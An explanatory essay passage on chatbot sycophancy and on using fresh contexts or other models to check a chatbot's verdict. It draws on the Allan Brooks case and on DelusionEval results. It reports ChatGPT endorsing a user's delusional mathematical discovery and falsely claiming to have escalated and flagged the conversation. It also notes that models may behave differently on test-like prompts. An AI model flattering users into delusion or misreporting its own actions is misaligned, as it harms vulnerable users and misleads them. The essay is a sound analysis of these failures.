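Conversations with chatbots can lead to much worse than inflated ratings. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), the discussion moved to the nature of mathematics, and ChatGPT soon told Brooks that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. When Brooks objected that he hadn't graduated from high school, ChatGPT replied that this gave him a unique perspective. He came to believe that the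 new mathematics could break encryption and contacted government authorities in the United States and Canada to warn them.

The episode lasted around three weeks and the conversation ran to more than a million words, as Nolan (2025) reports in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. Brooks began to have doubts when nobody answered his warnings. He took the claims to Google's Gemini, which eventually told him they weren't possible. When he then confronted ChatGPT, it admitted that none of it was real.

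This apparent success is weak evidence that a fresh context helps, because Brooks also changed the model. He was already doubtful, so he may have described the discovery to Gemini differently from how he had discussed it with ChatGPT. The word "eventually" also suggests that Gemini didn't reject the idea at once.

Putting a different model into the old conversation can help separate the model's effect from the context's. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to their chatbot use. Each tested model read the real transcript up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. Another model then checked that reply for behaviors such as endorsing a delusion.

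Delusional behaviors appeared at a rate of 86.2% in the original replies, most of which came from GPT-4o. When other models replied at the same points in the conversations, GPT-5.4 had a rate of 15.6% and Grok 4.20 without reasoning had about 70%. The original figure is too high for a fair comparison because the researchers selected passages where the chatbot had behaved badly. When GPT-4o answered again, its rate was 50.3%. The gap between that rate and GPT-5.4's 15.6% still shows that changing the model can make a large difference when the history stays the same.

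Conversation history also affected how models responded. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, a model failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. After they accounted for how often the same behavior appeared in earlier replies, 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional behavior by about 4 points but had no clear effect on sycophancy. These figures are approximate because the judge model matched human labels only 77.9% of the time.

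ChatGPT's admission to Brooks did not make that chat reliable again. It stopped endorsing his discovery but kept telling him what he wanted to hear. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyzed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that when Brooks said OpenAI needed to hear about the episode, ChatGPT claimed to be escalating the conversation for review and later said it had submitted "multiple critical flags". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could do neither.

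Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools had repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, but apparently nothing in the product acted on the flags. Among other changes, Adler recommends that companies gently encourage users to end long sessions and start new ones. That could interrupt a conversation like Brooks's even if the user doesn't suspect anything is wrong.

### Does the argument for the check hold up?

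The argument is that if a model rates the same plan differently in a fresh context, and the fresh context includes the relevant facts, then something other than those facts has influenced the original verdict. A simple model shows when this works. Let $m$ be the rating the plan deserves, $b$ the model's general bias toward plans like this one, and $h$ the effect of the conversation. Averaged over many runs,

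$$\bar y_{\text{conversation}} = m + b + h, \qquad \bar y_{\text{fresh}} = m + b$$

and the difference is $h$. With enough ratings and nothing else changed, a disagreement therefore does reveal an influence of the history. If the second verdict comes from another model with bias $b'$, the difference is $h + b - b'$, and a gap of 2 points could mean only that the other model is harsher. That is the trouble with reading the Brooks case as a test of context.

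**Agreement doesn't show that a verdict is correct.** $b$ drops out of the difference, as the trained warmth discussed earlier does. Suppose half of all plans are sound, and a model approves 80% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. A plan it approves is then 73% likely to be sound. If a second verdict's errors were independent of the first's, two approvals would raise this to 88%. But a second verdict from the same model tends to repeat the first. If the model again approves 90% of the sound plans it approved the first time and 60% of the unsound ones, two approvals raise the probability only to 80%.

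Song gives an example from writing *Cross-Context Review*. A fresh session reviewed a draft and found 15 errors, including mismatched numbers, but missed that 7 of the 15 bibliography entries had wrong or invented author names. Another fresh session, asked to verify the references, found those. For the shop, a specific question such as "Do the sales figures cover the rent?" may also reveal more than another request for a rating.

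**A fresh reviewer may lack facts it needs.** In Song's results, the errors that depended most on outside circumstances concerned whether something would function in its intended environment. Fresh sessions found 13% of those, compared with 18% for the first same-session review. Song didn't test that difference for significance, but it is what one would expect if the old session contained useful background. Fresh reviewers scored no better when they also saw the original request, but this doesn't show that background is unimportant, because the planted errors were in the work itself. Judging a plan to quit a job depends on background far more than judging a tutorial does.

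**A model may treat the check as a test.** A brief with a plan, a tidy list of facts and a request for a score resembles a benchmark item. If a model is stricter with such input, some of the gap comes from the brief's format rather than the forty turns of conversation. The fresh rating could still be the more careful one, but the user couldn't conclude from the gap that the friendly conversation had inflated the other. To check, the user can put the same plan and facts in an ordinary, slightly untidy message and run that in new chats too. If the tidy brief averages 5.2 and the untidy message 6.3, the format accounts for about a point.

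In Shapira and colleagues' tests, telling models that only a grader would see the answer made little difference, which is somewhat reassuring. But a model could also react to a prompt that looks like a test, even if it doesn't mention a grader.

### The same model, another model or a person

The same model in a fresh context is the best second judge of whether the conversation changed the verdict, because everything except the context can stay the same. Its agreement is poor evidence that the verdict was right, though, because the model keeps any bias it has, such as one toward small shops run by enthusiasts.

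A different model is more useful for objections than for ratings. Its rating of 5 is hard to compare with the original 8, but an objection that the first model never raised is worth checking. The second model should be a strong one, because the cheaper reviewer in Song's study offered little. To test whether the conversation affects the rating, the user can also give the second model the plan twice, in a fresh context and after the full forty turns. If its rating is also higher after the conversation, the effect isn't limited to the first model.

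Unlike any model, a human reviewer can find out things nobody has typed into the chat. An experienced shopkeeper, for example, could stand outside the empty premises on a wet Tuesday and count the passersby. We don't know how much better people would be at the rest of the job, because neither *Cross-Context Review* nor *More Rounds, More Noise* compared the models with human reviewers.

Human review can fail too, especially if the reviewer doesn't look closely. Adler recounts that when Brooks reported the episode to OpenAI's support team, a reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. Another ChatGPT user, James, spent $900 on a computer to free what he believed was a sentient being. According to Michigan Public, his friends knew he was excited about an AI project, but not how far it had gone. He recognized his own situation only when he read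 about Brooks in the New York Times. Likewise, a friend who hears only that someone is "thinking about opening a shop" needs to see details such as the rent before encouraging the plan.
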